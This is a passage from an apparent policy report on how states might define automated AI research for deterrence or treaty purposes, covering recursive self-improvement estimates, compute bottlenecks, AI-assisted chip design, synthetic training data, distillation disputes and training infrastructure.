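AI progress could also accelerate before AI R&D is fully automated. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that sustained acceleration would require each one-point gain on the index to raise the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. They estimate, very roughly, that each one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure has been growing.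 A company could therefore pass the 15% mark before it met a whole-process test, or meet that test and still fall short of the mark because new ideas had become too hard to find.

### The part that stays slow

A different formula covers the case in which AI speeds up only part of the work. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share s of the original working time k times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

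speed-up = 1/((1−s) + s/k)

If the work that takes up 80% of a new model's development time went ten times as fast and the rest went no faster, development overall would go 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 5, because the other 20% would take as long as before. In a survey in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated their productivity gain at roughly fourfold. If that gain applied to 80% of the development time, a new model would be developed only 2.5 times as fast.

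The formula makes a boundary hard to draw because the work that most limits progress can change as AI speeds up other work. Suppose a model takes ten months to develop, with eight for design, coding and experiments and two for the final training run. If AI makes the first eight months' work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 months. Making that work a hundred times faster than it was originally would save only about three more weeks. Halving the training run instead would save a month, making the whole project 5.6 times faster than it was originally. A threat that covered design, coding and experiments, but not the engineering that shortens training runs, would therefore leave out the work that could now do most to speed up the next model.

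Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result in their growth model. If AI improves one necessary component of an algorithm but not another, progress speeds up briefly and then stalls until AI begins to improve the other component too. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs. Some components have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at best become twice as fast. A state that watched only the easily automated work might therefore sabotage a project just before it would have stalled anyway.

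Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen in sequence and that the list of steps stays the same, but real development doesn't fit these assumptions neatly. At the CSET workshop, some participants expected faster progress to overcome each bottleneck soon after it appeared. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may spend more of their time checking that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly. If so, the activity that limits progress may be one that hardly exists when a government lists what counts as AI research.

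### Would scarce computing power stop a software-only loop?

The bottleneck researchers argue about most is computing power for experiments. In a software-only loop, the number of AI researchers would grow quickly while the number of chips stayed roughly constant, so more researchers would compete for the same chips.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its R&D computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate how this reliance on computing for experiments could affect λ/β. If computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips, as they assume, the ratio falls to a third of its previous value. All their central estimates then drop below 1, though the top of the interval for language models stays just above 1.

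They also tried a method that does not rely on counting papers. They compared the growth of research inputs, measured by OpenAI's computing spending and staff numbers since 2022, with the growth of software efficiency. Their figures imply a ratio of about 0.95 even before the correction for scarce chips.

Economists often assume that labour and equipment are even harder to substitute for each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that with such limited substitution, under one commonly used formula and a moderate setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster at today's level of computing. That limit would not reassure a rival, since a year's progress would still take only about 12 days.

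However, better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them. Another Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that progress could keep accelerating in this way even with a fixed stock of hardware.

Whether experiments that use less compute are enough depends on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software-only explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in step with the biggest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, because companies would use them to train bigger models, which would then require bigger experiments. If small experiments are good enough, the limit is much weaker. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers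 might learn to do this better.

However, some improvements show their value only at scale. The transformer brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when they do not. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that initial training becomes 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for frontier models. This favours the sceptics, because a laboratory confined to small experiments would have trouble recognising an advance like the transformer. A 2025 study tried to measure directly how well researchers can substitute for chips, using past changes in the prices of both, but its results were inconclusive.

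A company also need not rely on software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, advances in one field of research help the others, higher output pays for more research, and growth becomes explosive within six years. Six years is a long time for a government worried about the next few months, but the result suggests that a shortage of computing power may delay the loop rather than stop it.

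Ho and Whitfill want to settle the question by experiment, such as by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they invent. This would help, but testing whether ideas work at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. Toner and colleagues are less hopeful about evidence in general. At their workshop, participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could both explain contrary findings as temporary.

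Whether chips are the main constraint affects where the boundary should fall. If they are, automating the search for better algorithms achieves less than it seems to, so chip design and the engineering that gets more experiments out of each chip deserve more attention. If they are not, a rival could speed up dramatically with software work alone, and chip design would matter less in the short run.

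### Applying the test

The test by cause gives a plausible reason for including an activity, but it does not set a boundary. Activities shorten the time to the next model by different amounts, so somebody has to choose how large a reduction counts. Suppose a government chooses 20%. In the ten-month project, halving the training run saves one month, or 10%, so the engineers who could do it are outside the boundary. Once AI has sped up the other work and the project takes 2.8 months, halving the training run still saves one month, but that is now 36%, so the engineers are inside the boundary even though their own work has not changed. A company could easily fail to notice this change, and a foreign government would find it very hard to see.

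Judging activities one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If the ten months instead consisted of five equal steps, making any one of them ten times faster would save 18% of the total, which is below the 20% limit, but making all five ten times faster would cut the project to one month. A rival could correctly point out that no single activity was material. The government would have to assess the whole programme and then decide which parts to count as causes of the speedup, and the formulas provide no obvious way to divide the credit.

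Even if states agreed on a percentage, a foreign government would lack the data to apply it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much computing power AI companies use to run AI researchers, one of the main quantities in their calculation. In a dispute, a state that wanted to act could cite an estimate of 3.21 for λ/β, and the accused state could cite one of 0.38 from the same research.

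The phrase "a more capable model" is also open to dispute. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI might quickly get better at optimising its own training but improve much more slowly at tasks whose results are hard to check. A rival that fears new weapons should care mainly about the broad capabilities, but the loop of AI improving its own software can accelerate without them.

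Revenue from customers also lets an AI company buy more chips and train better models, which then bring in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening within individual firms. By a strict test of cause, selling chatbot subscriptions would therefore count as AI research, and automating the sales department could speed up the next model. Only the requirement that the effect come soon excludes sales, and it may not exclude them at a company that is growing very fast and can rent computing power within weeks.

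These problems make the test a poor way to word a threat. It is more useful to a government deciding which activities to list, because it prompts the government to consider how soon each activity would speed up the next model and what currently limits automated AI development. But the government would have to revise the list as those limits changed, and its rival would need to learn of each revision in time to comply.

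## Chip design and chip manufacture

AI now does a good deal of chip design, but it has done much less to shorten the time needed to manufacture chips and install them in data centres. A better chip is of no use until both steps are complete.

### From architecture to data centre

A new AI chip goes through roughly six stages, some of which overlap:

1. Architects decide what the chip should do and how to divide its area between arithmetic, memory and communication.
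2. Engineers write the logic, a detailed description of the circuits in a specialised programming language.
3. Engineers and software turn that description into a layout, which fixes the position of every component and wire.
4. Throughout the design, engineers run simulations to verify that the chip will behave as intended.
5. The company hands the finished design to a factory, a step called tape-out, and the factory prints the circuits on silicon.
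6. Engineers test the first samples and adapt their software. The factory then makes the chip in quantity, and data centres install it.

Designing a leading chip usually takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months and costs more than $400 million, according to *Design Conductor* by Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026). They work at Verkor, a startup that builds AI agents for chip design. By many estimates, over half the money goes to verification, because a faulty circuit can't be patched after manufacture and a new set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuits, can cost over $30 million.

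OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how long a fast project takes. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for such an advanced chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months, from mid-2024, when OpenAI was hiring the team, to about autumn 2025. OpenAI plans to start installing the chip by the end of 2026, which would be about 30 months after mid-2024 and about 14 months after tape-out by SemiAnalysis's count. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that most of the capacity will come later.

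### Where AI does the work

The best-known AI system for layout is Google's AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A neural network places a chip's large blocks, such as memories, one at a time on a grid. It is rewarded according to a fast, approximate estimate of the layout's quality, and it improves with practice on more chips. The researchers reported that its layouts for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, had better speed, power use and area than those produced by the best existing methods. Google has since used AlphaChip for three generations of TPU and calls the layouts "superhuman", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*.

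Other specialists doubted the results. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared Google's public code with several alternatives, including a strengthened form of simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that searches by trial and error. Google's team replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that its critics had skipped pre-training, the stage in which the network learns from earlier chips. The updated assessment covers the later AlphaChip release and Google's advice on pre-training, but still lists the pre-training method and the system's performance on larger designs as unconfirmed. Specialists with public code have argued for years over whether an AI tool beats an old algorithm, so a foreign government has little hope of measuring how much a secret tool contributes.

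Whenever Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it must redesign 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that this used to take eight engineers about ten months, and that an AI system now does it overnight, running on a single chip. Another system designs arithmetic circuits, including an adder that is 25% smaller in area than the one standard tools produce. But verification is still the longest stage of design, and Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, regards designing a whole processor from a prompt as a distant goal.

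Agents based on language models have since come closer to that goal, at least for small chips. In March 2026 Krishna and colleagues reported that their agent had taken a simple processor from a 219-word document to a finished layout in 12 hours. Verkor tested the processor only in simulation, where it performed about as well as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a version that could handle tasks 80 times larger. In 80 hours it designed an accelerator for running language models, based on a compression method that Google had announced in March. It also gave a network switch a circuit that sums results from several chips during AI training, though people wrote very detailed instructions for that job.

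In November the startup Architect Labs announced Frostbite, a general-purpose processor that AI systems designed from the instruction set to the final layout. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern conventional core. Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026) notes that the tests took place before any chip existed, and that the ratio falls to 3.83 on programs the AI had not used for tuning.

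People still guide most of this work, mostly by setting goals and checking results. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) points out that people chose the 25 test programs for Frostbite, and so decided what the chip should be good at. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, proposed directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design and verification. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes much the same division of labour for analog circuits, which have long depended on human craft. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 layout tasks and found that they were much better at understanding the concepts than at carrying out the work with the tools.

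Most of these projects would score a 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, because a person still supervises and approves the work. Verkor's team found that human review was the main bottleneck, which gives companies a motive to cut it back. But they also have a strong motive to keep it, because a mistake can waste a $30 million set of masks. People will probably stay involved in chip design longer than in software, so a whole-process test that covered chips would be harder to meet.

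### The case for covering chips

More efficient chips give AI researchers more computing power. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems used for comparison. A company short of electricity could use such chips to run correspondingly more copies of an AI researcher in the same data centre. OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training new models, but running AI researchers only requires inference.

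OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Its models sped up parts of the chip's design, and AI improved the arithmetic circuits. More efficient chips then make it cheaper to train and run better models. Shilov (2026) observed in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that it is hard to say how much AI contributed to the nine-month schedule, since OpenAI and Broadcom disclosed few details.

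Efficient chips also make a data centre easier to hide, which is MIRI's reason for restricting their design. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. If new chips did 1.9 times as much work per watt, a site using the same power could do the work of 19,000 H100s. The argument applies to deterrence as well as to treaties, because a state cannot sabotage a data centre it has not found.

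### The case against

The main argument for leaving chips out is that they take a long time to reach data centres. Jalapeño took 16 months to reach tape-out and another 14 after that, so even if AI had eliminated the first 16, the whole project would have been only about twice as fast. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with AI agents will reach tape-out in three to six months. They have a product to sell, but *RSI 的新闭环* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese survey of the industry, also finds design cycles falling from 18–24 months to less than a year. If the later steps still took 14 months, a chip conceived today would reach a data centre in 17 to 20 months, after a recursion lasting several months had already ended.

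Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) avoid most of this delay because engineers can rewire them after manufacture and run a new design almost at once. Verkor's agent designed its language-model accelerator for an FPGA. However, FPGAs are slower than purpose-built chips. The same agent's encryption circuit handled just over 100 gigabits a second on an FPGA, but over 400 in a layout for a purpose-built chip. FPGAs are therefore unlikely to replace the main chips in AI data centres, though they weaken any claim that hardware gains always take years.

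Delay also doesn't make the eventual gain smaller. OpenAI is already well into developing a second chip and has begun work on a third. Once a company is developing several generations at the same time, it may get a better chip every year, each the result of work done a year or two earlier. A state that ignores chip design must expect its rival to have much more computing power later.

A rival state would have time to prepare, and in some cases it could interfere without sabotage because so few companies supply the key parts and machines. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines. China has less of this leverage over American developers, but it can still use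 the warning time to build up its own supply.

Improvements in chip manufacture take even longer than better designs to affect AI research. Scher and colleagues nevertheless want tighter limits on chipmaking machines than on chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory keeps producing. That makes sense for a treaty meant to last decades. A threat meant to deter sudden acceleration should instead give chip design priority over manufacture, and software much higher priority than either.

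Companies also use design tools for products unrelated to AI research. Google's researchers tested AlphaChip's method mainly on AI chips but considered it suitable for any chip. Chip makers have used an AI tool from the design-software company Synopsys for more than 100 products, and its customers include STMicroelectronics, which makes chips for cars. A threat against automated chip design in general would therefore cover much of the electronics industry.

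A narrower threat could cover only the design of AI chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell today's AI chips from phone chips by their large, fast memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But some products fall in between, such as Verkor's accelerator, which runs language models but is intended for cars, drones and robots. A state worried about automated research would have to specify that its threat covers chips for large data centres, and a rival might then label its chips as car parts and build a data centre out of them.

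### A design tool sold to every chip maker

Suppose an AI agent at a design-software company, working without people, improves a layout program that every chip maker buys. Chips designed with the new version use 10% less power, whether they go into phones, cars or AI data centres.

Something close to this could happen soon. ChipAgents, which sells AI agents for designing and verifying chips, has raised about $134 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*). More than 120 companies use its technology (Darth Sahara, 2026, *ChipAgents привлекла ещё $60 млн на ИИ-платформу для проектирования чипов*). One customer, the chip company Rambus, is adopting it across its whole business (Evertiq, 2026, *Rambus, ChipAgents to accelerate chip design with agentic AI*). Investors have also backed newer firms such as Agentrys, which raised $24.5 million in August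 (Metinko, 2026, *Agentrys raises $24.5M for agentic chip design*).

If an AI agent improves a chip-design program, a list of restricted activities leaves it unclear whether that work counts as AI research. Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts the design of better AI chips, and the program is not a chip. But the draft also forbids members from aiding prohibited research by providing "controlled tools". Selling the program to a phone company would be lawful, but selling it to a designer of AI chips might not be. Epoch AI's overview of its task list does not mention chip design, so a boundary based on it would exclude the agent's work.

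The Sanders–Casar bill would apply to the agent based on what it can do. The agent has the forbidden capability if AI R&D includes chip design, and may have it even if not, because the skills overlap. Ricursive Intelligence, a company founded by AlphaChip's creators and valued at $4 billion, trained a language model for its chip-design platform and then released a general-purpose version. Its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents that version as a leading American open model for coding. A model that codes so well could probably also help with software for training AI models. Khanna's proposed ban would probably not apply, because the agent improves a layout program and not itself.

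Under a threshold based on effects, the improvement would count only much later and in other companies' results. An AI developer that had automated nothing itself might then come closer to its threshold because its supplier's chips had improved. The test by cause would exclude the tool for any state that looks less than a year ahead, but could include it over three years, depending on how much of AI progress comes from computing power.

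Excluding the tool seems right, because if everyone can buy it, the threatening state's own chip makers benefit too, and the improvement does little to widen a rival's lead. The software company may also be in a third country, or in the threatening state itself, and then the threat would have no sensible target.

The answer is less clear if an AI developer keeps the improved program for its own chips. OpenAI is developing a specialised chip-design model with Synopsys, according to Huxiu, and could in principle reserve some of the model's abilities for later versions of Jalapeño. The agent's work would be the same as before, but only one developer would gain from it. A government that cares about a rival's lead would have to find out who is allowed to use the tool, and it cannot learn that by examining what the agent did.

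## Generating training data

A developer can train on new data as soon as it exists, whereas a new chip takes more than a year to reach a data centre. AI systems now write much of the data for post-training, and they need little help from people once a company has set up the process. If data generation counts as AI research, some programmes may already meet an any-part test.

### What models write for other models

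The simplest generated data is synthetic text that one model writes, or rewrites from existing documents, to train another. Developers can be more selective when a program can check answers, as in mathematics and coding. A model tries each problem many times, the program checks the attempts, and the developer trains on the solutions that pass.

Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers used to pay people to rate them. With AI feedback, a technique that came largely from safety research, a model rates them instead, often against a written rubric. Models also create training problems. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that plants bugs in working software and writes a description of each one, so that a model can practise fixing them.

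AI agents also need somewhere to practise, such as a simulated shop with a database, tools and a way to check whether the agent has done its task. People build these environments slowly. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents an open pipeline that generated 1,000 of them, for settings that include shopping, finance and travel. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, covers a system in which one agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third states the problem.

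Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it can also help build their best ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training separate specialist models and then distilling them into the final model, in place of an earlier stage of reinforcement learning.

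### DeepSeek's pipeline, step by step

DeepSeek explained its automatic production of practice environments in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An AI agent does most of the work:

1. The agent receives a task category, such as planning a trip, and an isolated computer with a search tool. It finds or invents the data it needs, such as hotels and their prices, and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools for querying the database, for instance a function that lists every hotel in a city.
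3. It sets a simple task and writes two programs, one that solves the task using the tools and one that checks the solution. If the solution fails, the agent rewrites either program until it passes.
4. It makes the task harder in stages, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.
5. DeepSeek's model attempts the finished tasks, and DeepSeek discards any that it fails 100 times out of 100.

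This produced 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. DeepSeek also used 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks and 5,908 problems that a model solves by running code. AI systems wrote the questions for the search tasks and the trip-planning type, about 64% of the total. For search, one agent wrote questions about obscure subjects, several others tried to answer them, and another checked the results. The pipeline kept a question only if the reference answer was right and every attempt was wrong, which selected for gaps in the knowledge of DeepSeek's own models.

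On MCP-Universe, a test of how well models use software tools, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a score of 45.9%. The open models Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax M2 scored 35.6% and 29.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 50.7%. DeepSeek's model had not been trained with the test's tools or environments, so its skill must have carried over from other tasks. But these scores compare whole models, so they don't show how much the synthetic tasks contributed.

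A later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of better data. DeepSeek says that the model's post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" and that all the substantive changes were in the data pipeline, which automatically generated tasks and environments on a large scale. The model matched leading closed models on standard tests of agents. It also had a new architecture, so better data cannot explain all of its performance. But a threat that covered only new training algorithms would have covered none of the substantive changes in its post-training.

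### Production or research

Much of this work is routine production. Once DeepSeek had a working pipeline, making another thousand environments would have taken computing power but few new ideas. Anyone can run the open pipeline from *Agent World Model*.

How much the extra volume is worth is the subject of *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Let D_r be the number of real tasks, D_s the number of synthetic ones, and f the curve that links a model's result to the number of real tasks it trains on. The discount κ (kappa) then satisfies:

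result = f(D_r + κD_s)

If training on 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic tasks gives the same result as training on 14,000 real ones, each synthetic task is worth 40% of a real one, and κ is 0.4. The study compares nine ways of making tasks, with the same generating model and filters. For three of them, it also estimates the ratio of synthetic to real tasks at which training collapses. A developer that only generated more synthetic tasks would eventually reach that ratio, and someone would then have to find a better method.

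Finding a better method is research in any ordinary sense, and it involves deciding which tasks to generate, how to check them and which to discard. DeepSeek's agent already makes some of these decisions when it raises the difficulty, writes the checking program and adds tools. The last filter also adjusts automatically, because a stronger model solves tasks that an earlier one always failed, and those tasks then stay in the set. A model can therefore generate and check harder training tasks for its successor without anyone inventing a new algorithm.

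This feedback loop works best on tasks whose results are easy to check. DeepSeek chose tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify, and its V4.1-Flash model still trailed much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline for the semiconductor industry that starts from work scenarios reviewed by human experts. But this limit matters less for the skills that AI research needs most, because coding and experiments with a measurable result are easy to check.

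A boundary could cover changes to a data pipeline but not running it. It would then include a system that invents new ways to generate and test data. This boundary would be hard to apply to an agent that rewrites its own checking program during production, because the agent is changing the pipeline while running it. If an any-part test listed data generation as a single activity, DeepSeek would probably have met it by December 2025, or come close, depending on how much people were involved in choosing the task categories.

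### The disputes over distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It called distillation a legitimate method but objected to competitors using it covertly to copy capabilities. It also said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which is AI feedback from another company's model.

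The accusations grew in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Trained its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning; also used Claude to develop training environments and study model architecture |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and used saved exchanges for training |
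| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with requests from some users of coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Had Claude clean up captured reasoning, grade answers and write tasks with solutions and tests |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its customers' saved sessions through Claude to make training data |

Anthropic competes with all five companies, and although it can count requests, it has to infer who sent them and much of how the answers were used. OpenAI also alleged wide-scale distillation by Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its K3 model, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot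 AI* (2026). On 8 September, three American security agencies said in a joint advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, however, cites researchers who found real algorithmic advances in K3, and one who thinks the concern about distillation is largely overblown.

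The Chinese government rejects the accusations. On 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) said that they lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. This last argument is weak if laboratories can switch targets quickly, and Anthropic reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The day after the American advisory, the ministry called distillation "inherently a neutral technical method" and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to a translation of *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026).

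The ministry also accuses the United States of a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, has done so. It used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its first model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). But Kimi K2.5 is an open model that anyone can download, so Thinking Machines did not need fake accounts to use it.

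Both governments therefore accept the technique and disagree about permission. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the American advisory also calls distillation legitimate in itself. Permission matters for contracts and property, but it doesn't affect how fast the student model improves, so it is a poor basis for a deterrence trigger. Distillation from a rival's model mainly helps a follower catch up with an existing model, which is different from the runaway lead that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. But a blanket exemption would go too far, because Alibaba allegedly used the same access for research on model architecture, and DeepSeek distilled its own specialist models as part of building its most advanced model.

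### Customers, contractors and a rival's model

Xiaomi's customers used its models to write software for their jobs, and Xiaomi was selling them a service. According to Anthropic, the records of that use became training material when Xiaomi replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial partly to gather such material, but an outside observer would have seen an ordinary promotion. A boundary that covered every conversation that might later serve as training data would cover every chatbot, and every chatbot would meet an any-part test because chatbots answer without people. It makes more sense to apply the boundary when a developer selects, cleans or replays the records for training.

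Purchased data is harder to classify. Anthropic says that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's exchanges with Claude. Data purchases are usually less questionable than that. A vendor might generate driving scenes with AI and sell the same files to a carmaker and an AI developer, without knowing what either will do with them. If purchases don't count as AI research, a developer can keep automated work from being counted by moving it to a contractor, but if they do count, both the developer and a foreign government have to find out how the vendors made the data.

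In unauthorised distillation, a company in one country generates the data and a company in another trains on it. Suppose China had threatened to act against automated data generation in American AI programmes. Alibaba could have pushed Claude's American developer over that threshold, without the developer knowing, by sending Claude millions of requests for training examples. Responsibility therefore has to rest with whoever trains on the output, so monitoring where a model runs will not show whose programme the data is for.

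### Does the output train a general-purpose model?

These cases suggest that a threshold could count data generation as AI research if the data trains a general-purpose model, but not if it trains application-specific AI. Creating DeepSeek's practice environments would then count, but a hospital generating artificial X-rays to train a diagnostic tool would not. MIRI's draft treaty makes a similar distinction.

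Training data are hard to classify by intended use because developers often decide on the use only after the data exist. Programmers wrote millions of problem reports and fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub to repair their own software, and DeepSeek later turned some of them into its 24,667 coding tasks. *Micius-Flash* built its pipeline for semiconductor work and then used it to generate data for game development. A task from either field could be used to train a specialist model or a general one, and the task itself would not show which. People who publish an open pipeline know even less about who will use its output.

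Developers sometimes declare what data they trained a model on. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, states that the company trained Inkling on synthetic data but not on user data. It mentions "internal models and third party models" as sources without naming any. It is dated 15 July 2026, the day Inkling went on sale in Europe, which was too late for a threat to prevent the model's training.

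A state could instead apply the test when data enter a training run. It would then not have to guess what a developer intends, but it would get less warning. A rival could spend a year generating tasks for supposedly specialised products and then use them all at once on its best general model. The first clear sign would be a post-training run, which may leave too little time to respond.

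## Infrastructure engineering and ordinary software development

Once the data are ready, thousands of chips must process them for weeks, and infrastructure engineers keep those chips busy. These engineers seldom design models, so a definition of AI research could easily leave them out, but their work can speed up training as much as a good new algorithm.

### Keeping thousands of chips busy

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. Beam is the company's first openly downloadable model and has 501 billion weights. Its initial training took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia chips, and about four weeks of reinforcement learning followed on roughly 10,500. Infrastructure engineers had five main jobs:

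- They chose and combined kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip, so that chips spent less time waiting for data.
- They split the training run. A full saved copy of Beam in training takes up 7.7 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold, so each chip handles a slice. Chips that exchange the most data sat in the same rack, where the connections are fastest.
- They scheduled jobs. The company's scheduler ranks every job and pauses or moves the less important ones when a training run needs their machines.
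- They dealt with faults. When a chip, cable or power supply fails, training usually restarts from the last saved copy. Beam's initial training restarted 103 times.
- They served the model, which means running it to produce answers.

Reinforcement learning depends on serving (running a model to produce outputs), because the model must attempt tasks before it can learn from the results. In Beam's reinforcement learning, the machines that ran the model made up about 80% of the job's resources. A boundary that classed serving as commercial and excluded it would exclude the software that most of those machines were running.

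Infrastructure also affects model design. Early versions of Beam used larger units in the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another. Engineers found an error in the kernel for that size, switched to a smaller size with better kernel support, and saw no loss of quality. It would be hard to say whether this change was infrastructure engineering or research on model design.

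### What the gains are worth

One of Beam's kernels took up so much of each chip that the programs exchanging data between chips had to wait. Engineers replaced it with another existing kernel, which shortened each training step by 10%. The same chips could then complete about 11% more steps a day.

Better reliability brought a larger gain. For most of the initial training, 73.2% of the time went into progress that the company kept. Before the last fifth of the steps, engineers restarted the run with fixes that included different alert thresholds, a new interval between saved copies and better detection of faulty hardware. The share rose to 92.3%, so the run completed 26% more useful training per day. The whole run's productive work would have taken about 18 days at the new rate, compared with about 23 at the old one.

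Reflection AI also tests each proposed change to the model's design or data on a series of smaller models and calculates how much computing the old recipe would need to match the result. A difference of 5% or less may be noise, so the reliability fixes were equivalent to nearly five successive improvements of the smallest size the company can reliably detect. Together with the faster kernel, the fixes made training about 40% faster. At the threefold annual efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues cite, algorithmic progress takes nearly four months to produce the same improvement.

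The comparison overstates the value of infrastructure work in one respect, because reliability can improve only so far. A run that already makes progress 92.3% of the time can gain at most about 8% more productive time, while nobody knows how far algorithms can improve. Fault protection also matters mostly in large runs, where many parts can fail, whereas a faster kernel speeds up small experiments too.

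At the largest scale, fault recovery helps determine whether extra chips are worth having. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta's training runs on about 32,000 chips made progress 95–97% of the time. They estimate that with 100,000 chips something would fail every 18 minutes and recovery would take 10 of those minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Tripling the number of chips would thus yield only about 43% more useful work.

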